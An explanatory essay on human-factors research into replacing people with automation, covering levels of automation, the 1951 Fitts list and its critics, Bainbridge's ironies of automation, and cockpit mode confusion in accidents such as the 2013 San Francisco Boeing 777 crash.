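# Automation designed to replace people, and the human-factors critique of full automation

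## What does it mean to automate in order to replace people?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Businesses adopt much of it to get the same work done with fewer people. Lee and Seppelt report in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that cargo ships and oil tankers can sail with as few as 8 to 12 crew members, where forty years earlier they required 30 to 40. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment and how to design equipment to suit them, have followed this change since the middle of the twentieth century. Many of them are wary of it. They accept that machines do many things better than people, but they worry about the work of the people who remain.

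Replacement-oriented automation is designed to remove the person from a task, while support-oriented automation is designed to help a person who keeps an active part in it. Many aircraft have both kinds for the same job. An autopilot moves the control surfaces itself, through small actuators called servos, to hold the heading or altitude the pilot has chosen. A flight director displays bars on the instrument that shows the aircraft's pitch and roll, and the pilot steers by hand to keep the aircraft symbol lined up with them. The two usually run on the same calculations and differ only in who moves the controls. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the flight director as the "brain" that works out what the aircraft should do, and the autopilot as simply following its cues.

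Automation that supports people does not always reduce their work. A pilot who follows the flight director's bars by hand has to program it while flying the aircraft. The FAA warns that this greatly increases workload, so much that in many cases the pilot would do better to turn the flight director off. Whether automation counts as support or replacement also depends on the task. An autopilot replaces the pilot in holding a heading, but it is only an aid in the larger task of getting passengers to Denver, which still leaves the pilot plenty to do.

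### The control loop and its supervisor

Anyone who steers something repeats a loop of sensing the current state, deciding what to do, acting, and checking the result. Suppose a pilot sets the autopilot to a heading of 270 degrees, due west. The autopilot reads the current heading and bank angle, works out which way to turn and how far, and picks a bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less. Its servos then move the control surfaces, and it reads the heading again and corrects. A pilot flying by hand does all of this by eye and feel. People are "in the loop" when they take part in these steps, though Sheridan (2014) points out in *Automation as alien* that this is a matter of degree.

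Automating one step of a person's task tends to disturb the other steps. A driver keeps a car in its lane by watching the road and by feeling the forces in the steering wheel, and Lee and Seppelt note that automatic lane keeping may remove those forces while the driver can still see the road. When paper mills brought in automation, operators moved from the plant floor to control rooms and, as a side effect, lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on.

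The machine's control loop only works toward the goal it was set. In heading mode, an autopilot holds the chosen heading until the fuel runs out, regardless of the programmed route. If the pilot commands a climb that the engines cannot sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall, where the wings no longer give enough lift. So somebody has to keep checking whether the goal still makes sense, which adds a second loop around the first.

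This outer loop is called supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) gave an influential account of it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and arms that a person runs from a distance. Suppose an operator on a ship wants an undersea arm to take a nut off a bolt. The operator could guide every movement by hand, which is direct control. Under supervisory control, the operator instead shows the arm where the nut is, gives it a short program to grip, turn, pull and repeat if the nut hasn't come off, and then watches it work.

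Sheridan, in a text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience, so watching is only part of the job. The FAA's instructions for using an autopilot include many of the same tasks. The pilot specifies the track, confirms that the right mode has engaged and that the aircraft is following the track, checks the navigation source, and stays ready to fly by hand.

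The last of those instructions is to let the autopilot work or switch it off, and never to "help" it. Pilots who pushed on the controls while it was engaged have caused it to trim the aircraft to the limit, and the FAA attributes "more than a few" losses of control and crashes to this. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) distinguishes between sharing control, where a person and a machine work on one function at the same time, as with power steering, and trading control, where one hands the function over to the other. This kind of autopilot works by trading control, but a pilot who pushes on the controls while it is engaged is trying to share it.

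### Levels and stages

In the 1970s people commonly thought of a system as either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels to counter that idea, as Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* recounts. At level 1 the computer gives no help at all. A few of the higher steps are enough to show how the scale works. Imagine a storm across an aircraft's route:

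- At level 4 the computer suggests one detour, and the pilot does the rest.
- At level 5 it flies that detour if the pilot approves.
- At level 6 it allows the pilot a limited time to veto, and then goes ahead.
- At level 10 it chooses a detour, flies it and ignores the pilot.

If the pilot is busy or asleep, the aircraft continues toward the storm at level 5 but turns away at level 6.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, quote Sheridan's remark that the scale's level descriptions "have been taken more seriously than were expected". They point out that the original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers applied it to whole systems that include teams of people. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a proper order. A computer that lists options ranks near the bottom, but it has a large influence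 on the outcome if it filters the list and the person has no other way to find out what the options are.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a second dimension, which is the stage of the work that the machine takes over. They distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a system may be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at the next.

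Inagaki gives examples from the cockpit. Radar acquires information, and filters at the same stage can hold some of it back. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, on the reasoning that too many signals at once can do harm. The enhanced ground proximity warning system analyses information. It compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map, and colours the terrain on the display by its height relative to the aircraft. TCAS, which warns of mid-air collisions, reaches the decision stage. It calls out an instruction such as "climb, climb, climb", and the pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds. Inagaki places it at level 4 because it cannot move the controls and pilots may disregard it if they are sure it is wrong.

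Leaving the last stage to people can be dangerous. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a ground warning but did not retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, since no pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together.

On this scheme, the flight director and the autopilot are alike through the first three stages and differ in the fourth. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to combine both dimensions into one "degree of automation", which rises as the machine gains authority and as it moves into the later stages. The conventional view is that a higher degree improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails and a person must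 step in. Christopher Wickens, who wrote that part of the article, warns that this trade-off is far from inevitable. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether models of this kind describe how operators behave in complex real systems at all. Levels and stages are safer to use for describing machines than for explaining how people behave when using them.

### Three meanings of "full automation"

People use "full automation" for at least three different conditions, and a good deal of argument about it comes from sliding between them.

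Automating to replace people can mean having no person in the vehicle or the control room. An undersea teleoperator meets that standard even while somebody on a ship guides its every movement, so an empty vehicle is weak evidence of what a machine can do alone. Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel, but their operators may have remote staff who can help a car that gets stuck.

In the strict sense, full automation means that a machine performs the whole task, including handling its own failures, with no person needed during operation. Handling failures is the most demanding requirement. A machine that needs human help when something goes wrong does not qualify, however rarely that happens. People can still be present. An aircraft could in principle be fully automated with two pilots in the cockpit, as long as it never needed their help.

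In the most extreme sense, automating to replace people means having no person anywhere in the system. Nobody chooses the goals, writes the software, replaces worn parts or is responsible for any damage. It is hard to think of a machine in use that comes close to this.

Even in the strict sense, whether a machine is fully automated depends on the task. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the robot cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The cars were designed to drive a set course without help, and on that course one could call them fully autonomous, but they could not have gone to the shop for groceries. Some entries failed to finish but could follow a road without traffic, so they were fully autonomous at that smaller task. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues also distinguish self-sufficiency,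 which is getting by without outside help, from self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. Full automation in the strict sense requires only self-sufficiency. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner can clean a room without help while a person decides whether the room needs cleaning.

### The jobs that remain

In all but that most extreme condition, people still have work to do. Designers often assign it by default, automating every function for which the technology exists and giving people whatever is left. Researchers call this the left-over principle. People tend to be left with the same few roles.

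- The monitor watches the machine for signs of trouble. Sheridan describes pressure to move air traffic controllers in this direction, with software that spots possible collisions and alerts them. He asks whether a controller would then have time to drop another task, understand the situation, decide, and contact the aircraft.
- The exception handler takes the cases that the machine cannot. In an example of Inagaki's, pilots have set up an automatic landing when strong winds force a switch to the opposite runway, which lacks the equipment for one. They must now fly the approach by hand, over mountains and short of time.
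- The maintainer repairs sensors, updates software and keeps stored data current. A terrain warning is only as good as the map behind it.
- The remote helper does some of the exception handler's work from a distance, often with less to see and nothing to feel.
- The person held responsible answers for the result. Sheridan observes that blame is fairly easy to assign when hardware breaks. More often the case is murky: unusual weather, software that nobody designed for quite that situation, and a slight misunderstanding of what the automation was doing.

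One person may hold several of these roles. An airline pilot is monitor, exception handler and responsible person, and switches from monitoring to handling exceptions at the takeover, the moment when a person must resume control from automation. Full automation in the strict sense would eliminate the monitor, the exception handler and the remote helper, but it would still need maintainers and someone responsible for what it did.

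### The critique and the case against it

Critics of replacement, such as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), argue that automating a task seldom removes people from the system and leaves them with the parts that designers could not automate. These include watching a machine that nearly always works, which people do badly, and taking over when it fails, which requires skills and an understanding of the current situation that they no longer get from doing the job. A system designed to need people less can therefore be less safe than one that keeps them active, even if the machine does the routine work better.

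The strongest reply is that these problems come from partial automation. People also tire, lose attention and make mistakes, and a machine that can handle its own failures never needs a person to take over. On this view, where such a machine is possible, the work should be fully automated, because keeping a person in the loop only preserves a source of error.

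## How did the Fitts list divide work between people and machines, and was it right?

Anyone who automates part of a job has to decide which parts people will do and which parts machines will do, a decision human-factors researchers call function allocation. The best-known guide to it is the Fitts list, eleven statements from 1951 about what people do better than machines and what machines do better. It is also called MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

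The list comes from a study of air traffic control. The Air Navigation Development Board, which was developing equipment for a future US control system, paid for the study because it wanted a long-range plan for research on the people who would use the system. The National Research Council's Committee on Aviation Psychology oversaw the work. Ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, spent the summer of 1950 visiting aviation facilities and questioning their staff, and wrote a first draft over ten days in August. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) argued in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* that the decision to build any piece of equipment comes down to the question "What should men do and what should machines do?" They had few firm answers. They mostly proposed further research and offered the list as a starting point.

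### Four ways to control traffic

Before comparing people with machines, Fitts and colleagues sketched four systems that engineers might build:

- Fully automatic control, with no human operators. People would only make and maintain the equipment.
- Automatic control with human monitors, who would take over in an emergency.
- Semi-automatic control, in which machinery does most of the work and people routinely perform certain critical functions, such as planning and making decisions.
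- Control by people, with better displays, computers and communication links than the controllers of 1951 had.

Fitts and colleagues were most doubtful about using people to monitor machines. They called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping a person alert, and urged "great caution" in assuming that people could watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. People who have little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) puts the limit of focused attention at 20 to 30 minutes. Even a timely alarm might not be enough, because nobody can make intelligent decisions in an emergency without knowing where the traffic is and where it was shortly before.

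They proposed that machines monitor people, rather than the reverse. For example, equipment should make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways had long worked in much this way, with men keeping the traffic moving and mostly automatic equipment guarding against collisions. They also thought people should have active and interesting tasks, since activity keeps them alert, informed and in practice.

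Fitts and colleagues also expected deskilling, in which people lose an ability through lack of practice or never acquire it. A pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in flying by hand, and one who routinely used automatic landing equipment might lose the skill of landing. They had also found that most control centres had new flight-tracking boards, placed so that the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. Assistants therefore learned little about the controller's job from working beside one.

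Much of this was informed opinion. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee, wrote in the foreword that some readers might dispute the claim that people are poor monitors. The psychologists conceded that people already monitored electrical substations, and they wanted someone to test the claim in places such as power plants and military lookout posts. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, complain that later researchers gave Fitts and colleagues no credit for issuing these warnings decades before the problems were widely felt.

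### The eleven statements

The list gives people six strengths and machines five. The rows do not pair off.

| People surpass present-day machines in | Present-day machines surpass people in |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
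| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

"Present-day" meant 1951, and Fitts and colleagues warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build later.

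Some entries rest on measurements. On a dark night the human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away. In one experiment, pilots sat blindfolded in an aircraft until they lost their bearings, then looked at the instruments and tried to level the plane. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls, and an autopilot would have responded much faster.

Other claims in the list rest on everyday observation. People recognise their own car from any angle, clean or dusty, and no instrument of the time was as versatile. Induction meant forming a new principle from many observations, as Einstein did with the idea behind his theory. Judgement meant drawing on experiences similar but not identical to the present situation. A machine would try only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for.

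Fitts and colleagues were less sure how people and machines compared under overload, and left it off the list. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, and people who knew the work thought switchboard operators would have got at least some of the calls through.

### One controller's job, divided by the list

Consider a controller at a busy airport in the early 1950s who has to bring a stream of aircraft down onto one runway. They arrive at irregular intervals and must land one at a time, a safe distance apart. The job divides roughly as follows:

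- Understanding the pilots over the radio takes pattern perception and long memory, so it stays with a person. Fitts and colleagues cite Air Force studies in which 75 to 90 per cent of the content of messages to the tower was redundant. A controller who knows what to expect can follow talk that a newcomer finds almost unintelligible.
- Working out a landing order, and a path for each aircraft, is deduction once the positions and speeds are known. It goes to a machine.
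- Remembering an altitude until the aircraft has left it, and then forgetting it, is brief storage followed by erasure. That is a machine's job too.
- Checking each new instruction against all the others is routine, and a machine should do it.
- Keeping track of a dozen aircraft at once also goes to a machine, because people can attend properly to only one thing at a time.
- Helping a pilot who has a failing engine, little fuel and a problem that nobody in the tower has met before requires improvisation and judgement, so it stays with the controller.

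The list leaves the controller with the radio and the emergencies. But to help a pilot with a failing engine, the controller has to know where all the other aircraft are. Controllers who directed the aircraft themselves already knew, because they had just put them there. Applied one task at a time, the list leads to something close to automatic control with a human monitor, which Fitts and colleagues thought was the worst job to give a person. They compared abilities one by one, although their warnings were about how one task prepares a person for another.

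The result also depends on how one describes the tasks. Choosing a landing order is deduction if everything goes to plan, but it looks more like judgement if a storm is closing in and two of the pilots are inexperienced. The list has no rule for deciding which description is right.

### Are people and machines comparable?

The best-known objection to the list came from Jordan (1963), who, according to de Winter and Dodou, granted that its facts were all correct but objected to the comparison itself. To ask whether a person or a machine does a task better, one must describe the task in terms that fit both, such as speed, force or the number of errors, and these are the terms engineers use to describe machines. An engineer can then use the description as a specification and eventually build a machine that meets it better than a person does. A comparison that looks neutral therefore tends to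 end with the person's removal. To the extent that man is comparable to a machine, Jordan wrote, "we do not really need him any more". Jordan proposed treating people and machines as complementary, each supplying what the other lacks.

Fitts had noticed the same paradox a year earlier. He reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably build a device that performed it as well or better. If engineers could not, he wrote, this "simply indicates our ignorance of the answers to fundamental problems of psychology".

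Jordan moves too quickly from describing a task to building a machine for it. "Recognise this car from any angle" is a clear specification, but engineers took decades to build a machine that met it. Nor do they need to understand how people do a task before a machine can do it, because a machine can learn from examples an ability that nobody has managed to describe. This weakens Jordan's reasoning but strengthens the conclusion, since machines may eventually do even tasks that nobody can describe in mechanical terms.

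De Winter and Dodou reply that the paradox does not apply to the list, because the list assigns people some abilities, such as induction, that nobody could describe mechanically. This was a good answer while machines lacked those abilities, but it does not justify keeping people in the system once machines acquire them.

The paradox does not show that people and machines complement each other, either. If comparisons tend to favour machines, that may be because machines really are improving, and a person who supplies nothing the machine lacks does not complement it. Jordan's position requires evidence from particular jobs that a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone.

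### Cost, context and missing data

Alphonse Chapanis was one of the ten psychologists who wrote the 1951 report, and by 1965 he was among its critics. De Winter and Dodou cite him and Price (1985) among the many who noted that the list omits much, including cost, fatigue, job satisfaction, differences between individuals and the organisation around the job. The list also doesn't help assign tasks that, as Price observed, suit neither people nor machines, or suit both equally well.

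Fitts and colleagues deliberately left out cost. They thought there was probably one best combination of people and machines for any fixed budget, and that research on human abilities could supply only part of the data needed to find it.

Decades later, most of those data were still missing. Price and Pulliam, in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, describe a study for the US Department of Defense in which they and their colleagues reviewed the research literature and the histories of recent procurements. The department's regulations required designers to allocate functions as a step in the design, but the researchers could not find a single case in which anyone had done this systematically for a whole system. Other researchers had proposed methods more elaborate than a list, including computer simulations, but most of these never reached working form or depended on large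 bodies of reference data that did not exist. The methods also helped more with physical tasks than with the thinking that makes up most of the work in a nuclear control room.

Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983), in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, called allocation "an intractable problem" that gets worse as systems grow more complex. They contrasted nuclear plants with early cars. Over thirty years, several hundred carmakers built thousands of models, and the designers drove cars themselves, so they arrived at a good set of controls without any theory of who should do what. A nuclear plant takes years to build, and its designers do not operate it. They observed that designers of complex systems tend "to automate to the limits of affordable technology" without asking whether they should, which is the left-over principle.

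Their procedure begins with the clear cases. A function must go to a machine if regulations require it, if the surroundings are too dangerous for people, or if the response has to be faster than a person can manage. It may have to go to a person if somebody must devise a strategy, detect a trend or decide what an event means. A team of experts then uses its judgement to allocate the many remaining functions, checks whether a person could do the resulting job and would accept it, and revises the design if not. The checking was an advance on a list, but the sorting was less new, since it still gave machines the work that needed speed and people the work of recognising patterns.

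Fitts later changed his mind about the list. In 1962 he wrote that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list", and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Fuld (2000) concluded that function allocation was a useful theory but not a practical method. Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected the whole question of who does what, arguing that automation transforms the work it is supposed to divide.

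### The case for the list

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory that explains designers' decisions, not as a guide for making them. In their view, its central claim is that designers automate a function when a machine does it better than a person, and otherwise leave it to people. De Winter and Dodou find that this fits aviation, robotics and driving, where machines mostly took over data gathering and routine control and left diagnosis and planning to people.

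De Winter and Dodou also think the rival methods are worse. Some are precise but narrow. For example, one group of researchers calculated a driver's workload from age, speed and the curvature of the road to decide how long a car should delay its messages to the driver. De Winter and Dodou doubt that such calculations would hold on a real road. Other methods are so broad that they hardly answer the question. Flow charts list the factors a designer should consider without settling whether to automate, and theories of complementarity are hard to test because they seldom make predictions that could turn out false. A 1997 review found that practitioners still used the Fitts list, or a variant of it, more than any other technique.

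The criticism of the rivals is fair, but the list's success as a prediction is less impressive. Fitts and colleagues wrote that machines excel "in the kinds of things we have already turned over to them". They based the list partly on existing automation, so it naturally fits that automation.

Pulliam and colleagues' observation also suggests a different rule, that designers automate whatever they can afford to, whether or not the machine does it better. The two rules usually predict the same thing, but Pulliam and colleagues report that many automated systems were less satisfactory than the manual ones they replaced, which is easier to explain by the affordability rule.

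Defending the list this way also means giving up what most users want from it. Cummings, who has spent years teaching engineers to consider people early in a design, finds that they want clear rules, preferably with numbers. Most have little training in how people work with complex systems, and many see the person as a disturbance to design out. Such readers take a two-column table as permission to replace people, whatever its authors intended. This may explain the list's long use at least as well as its merits as a theory do.

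### The human column in late 2026

De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries to judge the eleven statements. Respondents considered machines superior in three of the six strengths the list assigned to humans: detection, perception and long-term memory. The survey measured beliefs, which are weak evidence of what machines can do, but the beliefs were mostly sound, and machines have improved a great deal since.

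The weakest entry on the Fitts list was always the claim that people are better than machines at detecting faint light and sound. Fitts and colleagues noted that machines could respond to kinds of light and sound that people cannot see or hear, and instruments can now register single particles of light.

People kept their advantage in perception longer. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou noted that computers could already beat people at recognising faces and reading lips under certain conditions. In 2014 Cummings still thought that computer vision lagged far behind human sight in many respects, and gave the example of a driverless car trying to follow a traffic officer's gestures. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic. Bad weather and unusual scenes can still cause trouble, but designers can no longer assume that a person will see patterns better than a machine.

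The 1951 claim about memory was more about recall than storage. Machines could hold facts but could not find the relevant one for a new problem. Search engines and language models can now find relevant facts in far more text than anyone could read.

Fitts and colleagues illustrated flexibility by asking readers to think how many ways the paragraph they were reading could be written. A language model can now produce as many versions as anyone requests. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, also change their approach when the first attempt fails, without anyone having to plan the alternatives.

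Of all human abilities, induction was the one Fitts and colleagues were most certain machines lacked. Machine learning is a form of induction because it draws general patterns from masses of data, and de Winter and Dodou already classed it as induction in 2011. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to predict the shapes of proteins from others whose structures biologists had already measured. Biologists had worked on this problem for about fifty years. AlphaFold generalises from a mass of observations, which Fitts and colleagues thought only people could do, though unlike Einstein it does not state the pattern it finds as a principle that people can read.

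The remaining item, judgement, is the hardest to test because people disagree about what good judgement is. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), a systematic review of 123 sources for the nuclear industry, found that few mentioned the Fitts list by name. But nearly all the sources that discussed how to keep people involved reserved decisions for a person, which the reviewers attributed to machines' lack of judgement and expertise. The sources date back to 1983, and many are older than the systems designers would now apply them to. The reviewers also acknowledge that AI in some cases rivals or exceeds people at tasks once thought uniquely human. The agreement among the sources is therefore better evidence of what researchers have long recommended than of what machines cannot do.

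### What remains of the list

The list was largely right about the machines of 1951. It would be wrong as a permanent division of labour, but Fitts and colleagues never offered it as one. The problem is the rule readers took from it, that each task should go to whichever does it better, person or machine. Under that rule, machines would get every task if they became better than people at everything on the list.

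Even if machines outperformed people on every item in the Fitts list, they would not be fully automated in the strict sense, which requires a machine to handle its own failures. The list compares people and machines when both are working properly, and it omits the ability to notice that a sensor has iced over and that every calculation since has been wrong.

Cummings replaces the Fitts list's columns with a scale that runs from practised skills, such as holding an aircraft steady, through following rules and reasoning from knowledge, to expertise. How far up the scale a machine can go depends on how uncertain the situation is and how reliable its sensors are. Driverless mining trucks follow their routes so exactly that they wear ruts in the ground, and engineers had to program in some variation. In 2009, after an airliner lost its engines over New York, the captain had to decide whether to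 try for an airport or land on the Hudson River, while the aircraft's computers helped to hold the right glide. Cummings still assigns expertise to people, which is much the same assumption that Fitts and colleagues made about judgement. But it is better to ask how well a particular machine can sense and predict a particular situation than to ask what people are good at, and that question still applies as machines improve.

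Some functions need neither a person nor a machine to control them. In the nuclear review's example, a tube bursts in a steam generator and the operator follows a procedure to isolate it, while natural circulation moves cooling water over the fuel. A designer who asks only whether a person or a machine should control the cooling may overlook a reactor that cools itself.

There may also be reasons other than ability to keep people involved. Price and Pulliam wrote that computers cannot set objectives. A modern AI system can propose objectives, but the people a power plant serves may still want to choose what it is for. The Fitts list doesn't help with that decision because it is about performance.

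The warnings that came with the list have held up much better, because they apply whenever a machine sometimes needs a person's help, regardless of which tasks it does badly. The controller in the example above could now let software handle the radio as well. If the software still needs help with the failing engine, the controller has nothing to do until the engine fails.

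## Why does removing people leave them the tasks that machines cannot do?

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and investigators listed operator errors among the causes. Managers, designers and regulators then called for removing operators from such systems, as Strauch (2018) recounts in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. Bainbridge's paper came out four years after the accident. It is five pages long and reports no experiment of its own, but it is still the standard explanation of why that advice tends to go wrong. The argument runs roughly as follows:

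1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can specify in advance.
2. The parts they cannot specify are mostly rare, irregular or poorly understood.
3. People receive those parts as an arbitrary collection of tasks, with little support for doing them.
4. People used to manage the difficult parts with skills and knowledge they had picked up from the easy ones.
5. So the better the automation, the harder the human work that remains.

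Bainbridge claims that the same fault becomes harder to deal with once a machine has taken over the routine work, because operators lose the skills and knowledge they maintained by doing that work. This is a stronger claim than saying that the remaining tasks are harder on average, which is nearly true by definition. Removing the easy questions from an exam raises the average difficulty without making any single question harder.

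### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's ironies start with a designer who considers operators unreliable and inefficient and so wants to eliminate them. But designers also make mistakes, which she says can be a major source of operating problems. She gives no figures because the people who collected them found them hard to interpret and did not want to publish them.

Designers' low opinion of operators persisted. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that some designers responded to evidence that pilots and cockpit automation were working badly together by saying that the equipment had "performed as designed" and that the humans had been erratic. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a look back at Bainbridge's paper, defends the human variability that such designers want to remove, because few of the usual human-factors solutions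 would work without it.

Designers who try to eliminate operators still need them to watch the machine, and to take over or call someone more experienced when it goes wrong. Operators need time to learn what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge reports that those who controlled a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

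A company installs a computer because it makes decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The computer can weigh more factors than a person can, more precisely and faster, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls the checking task impossible, and asks on what basis the operator can accept or reject the computer's decision if human judgement was not good enough to make it.

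Bainbridge's point is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who could not write a railway timetable can still see when one puts two trains on the same track at the same time. An operator can also notice things the computer has no sensor for, such as smoke. Her point holds best where a wrong decision looks much like a right one. A designer can make such decisions easier to check by having the computer use methods and a pace that a person can follow. As she notes, this may sacrifice some of the efficiency that justified using the computer.

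Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because operators who almost never have to intervene don't learn on the job the way those who handle alarms every day do. The training is also hard to design. Instructors can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so they have to teach general strategies for solving problems. Bainbridge finds it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

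Airlines have tended to do the opposite of what she recommended. Woods and Sarter found that people expected investment in automation to reduce the cost of training. They also found that when training methods improved, economic pressure led airlines to shorten courses rather than teach more. Training managers told them that courses covered a set of basic functions and left pilots to learn the rest on regular flights. Strauch quotes a 2013 FAA review that found the same.

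Bainbridge also thought that jobs that are both very boring and very responsible are among the worst. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that some operators minded losing the work itself.

### The left-over principle

The left-over principle produces jobs like this without anyone intending it, and each decision to automate may be sensible. If an automatic valve saves more in wages than it costs, the plant should probably buy it, and the same goes for the next valve.

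Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens objected to this reasoning in the 2000 article that set out the four stages of automation. They argued that designers who automate every subsystem where it pays leave the operator to manage whatever results, and that combining the best individual subsystems does not usually produce the best overall system. They accepted that low cost and technical feasibility are good reasons to automate, but only if people can still do their part in the finished system.

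Alarms are a good example. Each instrument has its own alarm, which goes off when a reading crosses a fixed limit. In a control room with hundreds of instruments, one fault can set off many alarms at once, and Bainbridge says all the flashing lights will confuse the operator rather than help. No single alarm is badly designed, so an engineer who improved them one at a time might never find the problem.

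Some of the tasks left to people are easy. Bainbridge notes that people keep some work because the product is not worth the cost of automating it, so an operator may sweep up as well as handle the occasional emergency. Automation tends to remove moderately difficult work that is frequent enough to be worth automating and regular enough to specify. This is bad for beginners, who usually learn on such tasks.

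### An invented example: 1,000 payments a day

Suppose a bank employs a clerk to check 1,000 payments a day for fraud. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Of these, 980 are routine and take 20 seconds each. The other 20 are hard and take five minutes each, because the clerk has to look into the customer's history and perhaps call them. The whole job takes just over seven hours. The bank then buys software that handles the 980 routine payments.

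The clerk now handles 20 payments a day instead of 1,000, but gets no less practice at hard payments and may get more. Twenty hard payments take only 100 minutes, so the bank will probably also give the clerk the hard payments from three other desks, for a total of 80 a day. This counts in favour of automation, at least where hard cases are common enough to pool. Pooling helps less in a power station, where an operator may wait years for a serious fault.

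The average payment now takes five minutes instead of about 26 seconds, although no individual payment takes longer. A day of 80 hard payments is also more tiring than the old workday, because there are no easy ones in between.

The slowest loss is knowledge of what normal payments look like. A clerk who has handled routine payments for years knows that builders often pay suppliers in round sums on Fridays, so a large one from a building firm raises no suspicion. A clerk hired after the software arrived has only seen payments that a person or the software considered odd, so the builder's payment looks suspicious too and takes longer to clear. The stronger claim in Bainbridge's argument is that the same task becomes harder because the person doing it has changed.

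The example also leaves out that the software now selects the 20 hard payments. If it misclassifies one hard payment a day as routine, nobody looks at that payment, whereas the clerk used to see them all. The bank could ask the clerk to check the software's work, but checking 981 payments at 20 seconds each would take almost five and a half hours and remove most of the saving.

### The substitution myth

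Critics of replacement dispute the assumption made so far, that a job is a fixed set of tasks from which a machine removes some. They call this the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. De Winter and Dodou trace the term to a 1997 text by Sarter, Woods and Billings. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, add that people have to adapt their skills and routines to the machine.

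Much of the change consists of new tasks. Someone has to program the machine, keep track of what it is doing and coordinate with it. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites research by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy that found that even when a machine performs a task completely, the operator has the additional task of monitoring it.

Cockpit automation has many modes, which are settings that change how the equipment behaves and how it responds to the same pilot action. Woods and Sarter studied pilots through conversations, surveys, incident reports and simulator flights. They paraphrase pilots as asking what the automation was doing now, what it would do next and how they had got into this mode. Surprises were most likely when the equipment changed mode without a direct instruction, the crew had an incomplete idea of how it worked, and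 the displays showed little of what it was about to do. Pilots generally discovered the misunderstanding from what the aircraft did, for example when it flew through the altitude where they expected it to level off.

In July 2013 this kind of mode confusion contributed to the crash of a Boeing 777 at San Francisco, which killed three people. The pilots were relying on the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed. During the approach one of them reduced the thrust by hand, and the autothrottle switched to a mode that no longer controlled speed. According to Strauch, the only sign of this was a small visual cue, with no sound, while the crew were busy with the flight path. They noticed the low speed seconds before the aircraft struck the edge of the runway, too late to recover.

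Without an autothrottle, a pilot has to hold the right speed, which is demanding but easy to understand. The autothrottle on this flight had not broken, but its pilots needed to know which mode it was in, which of their actions could change that mode, and whether it was still controlling the speed. Investigators blamed the crew in part for not monitoring the airspeed. That is fair, but the crew would have had less reason to neglect it if they had known they had to control it themselves.

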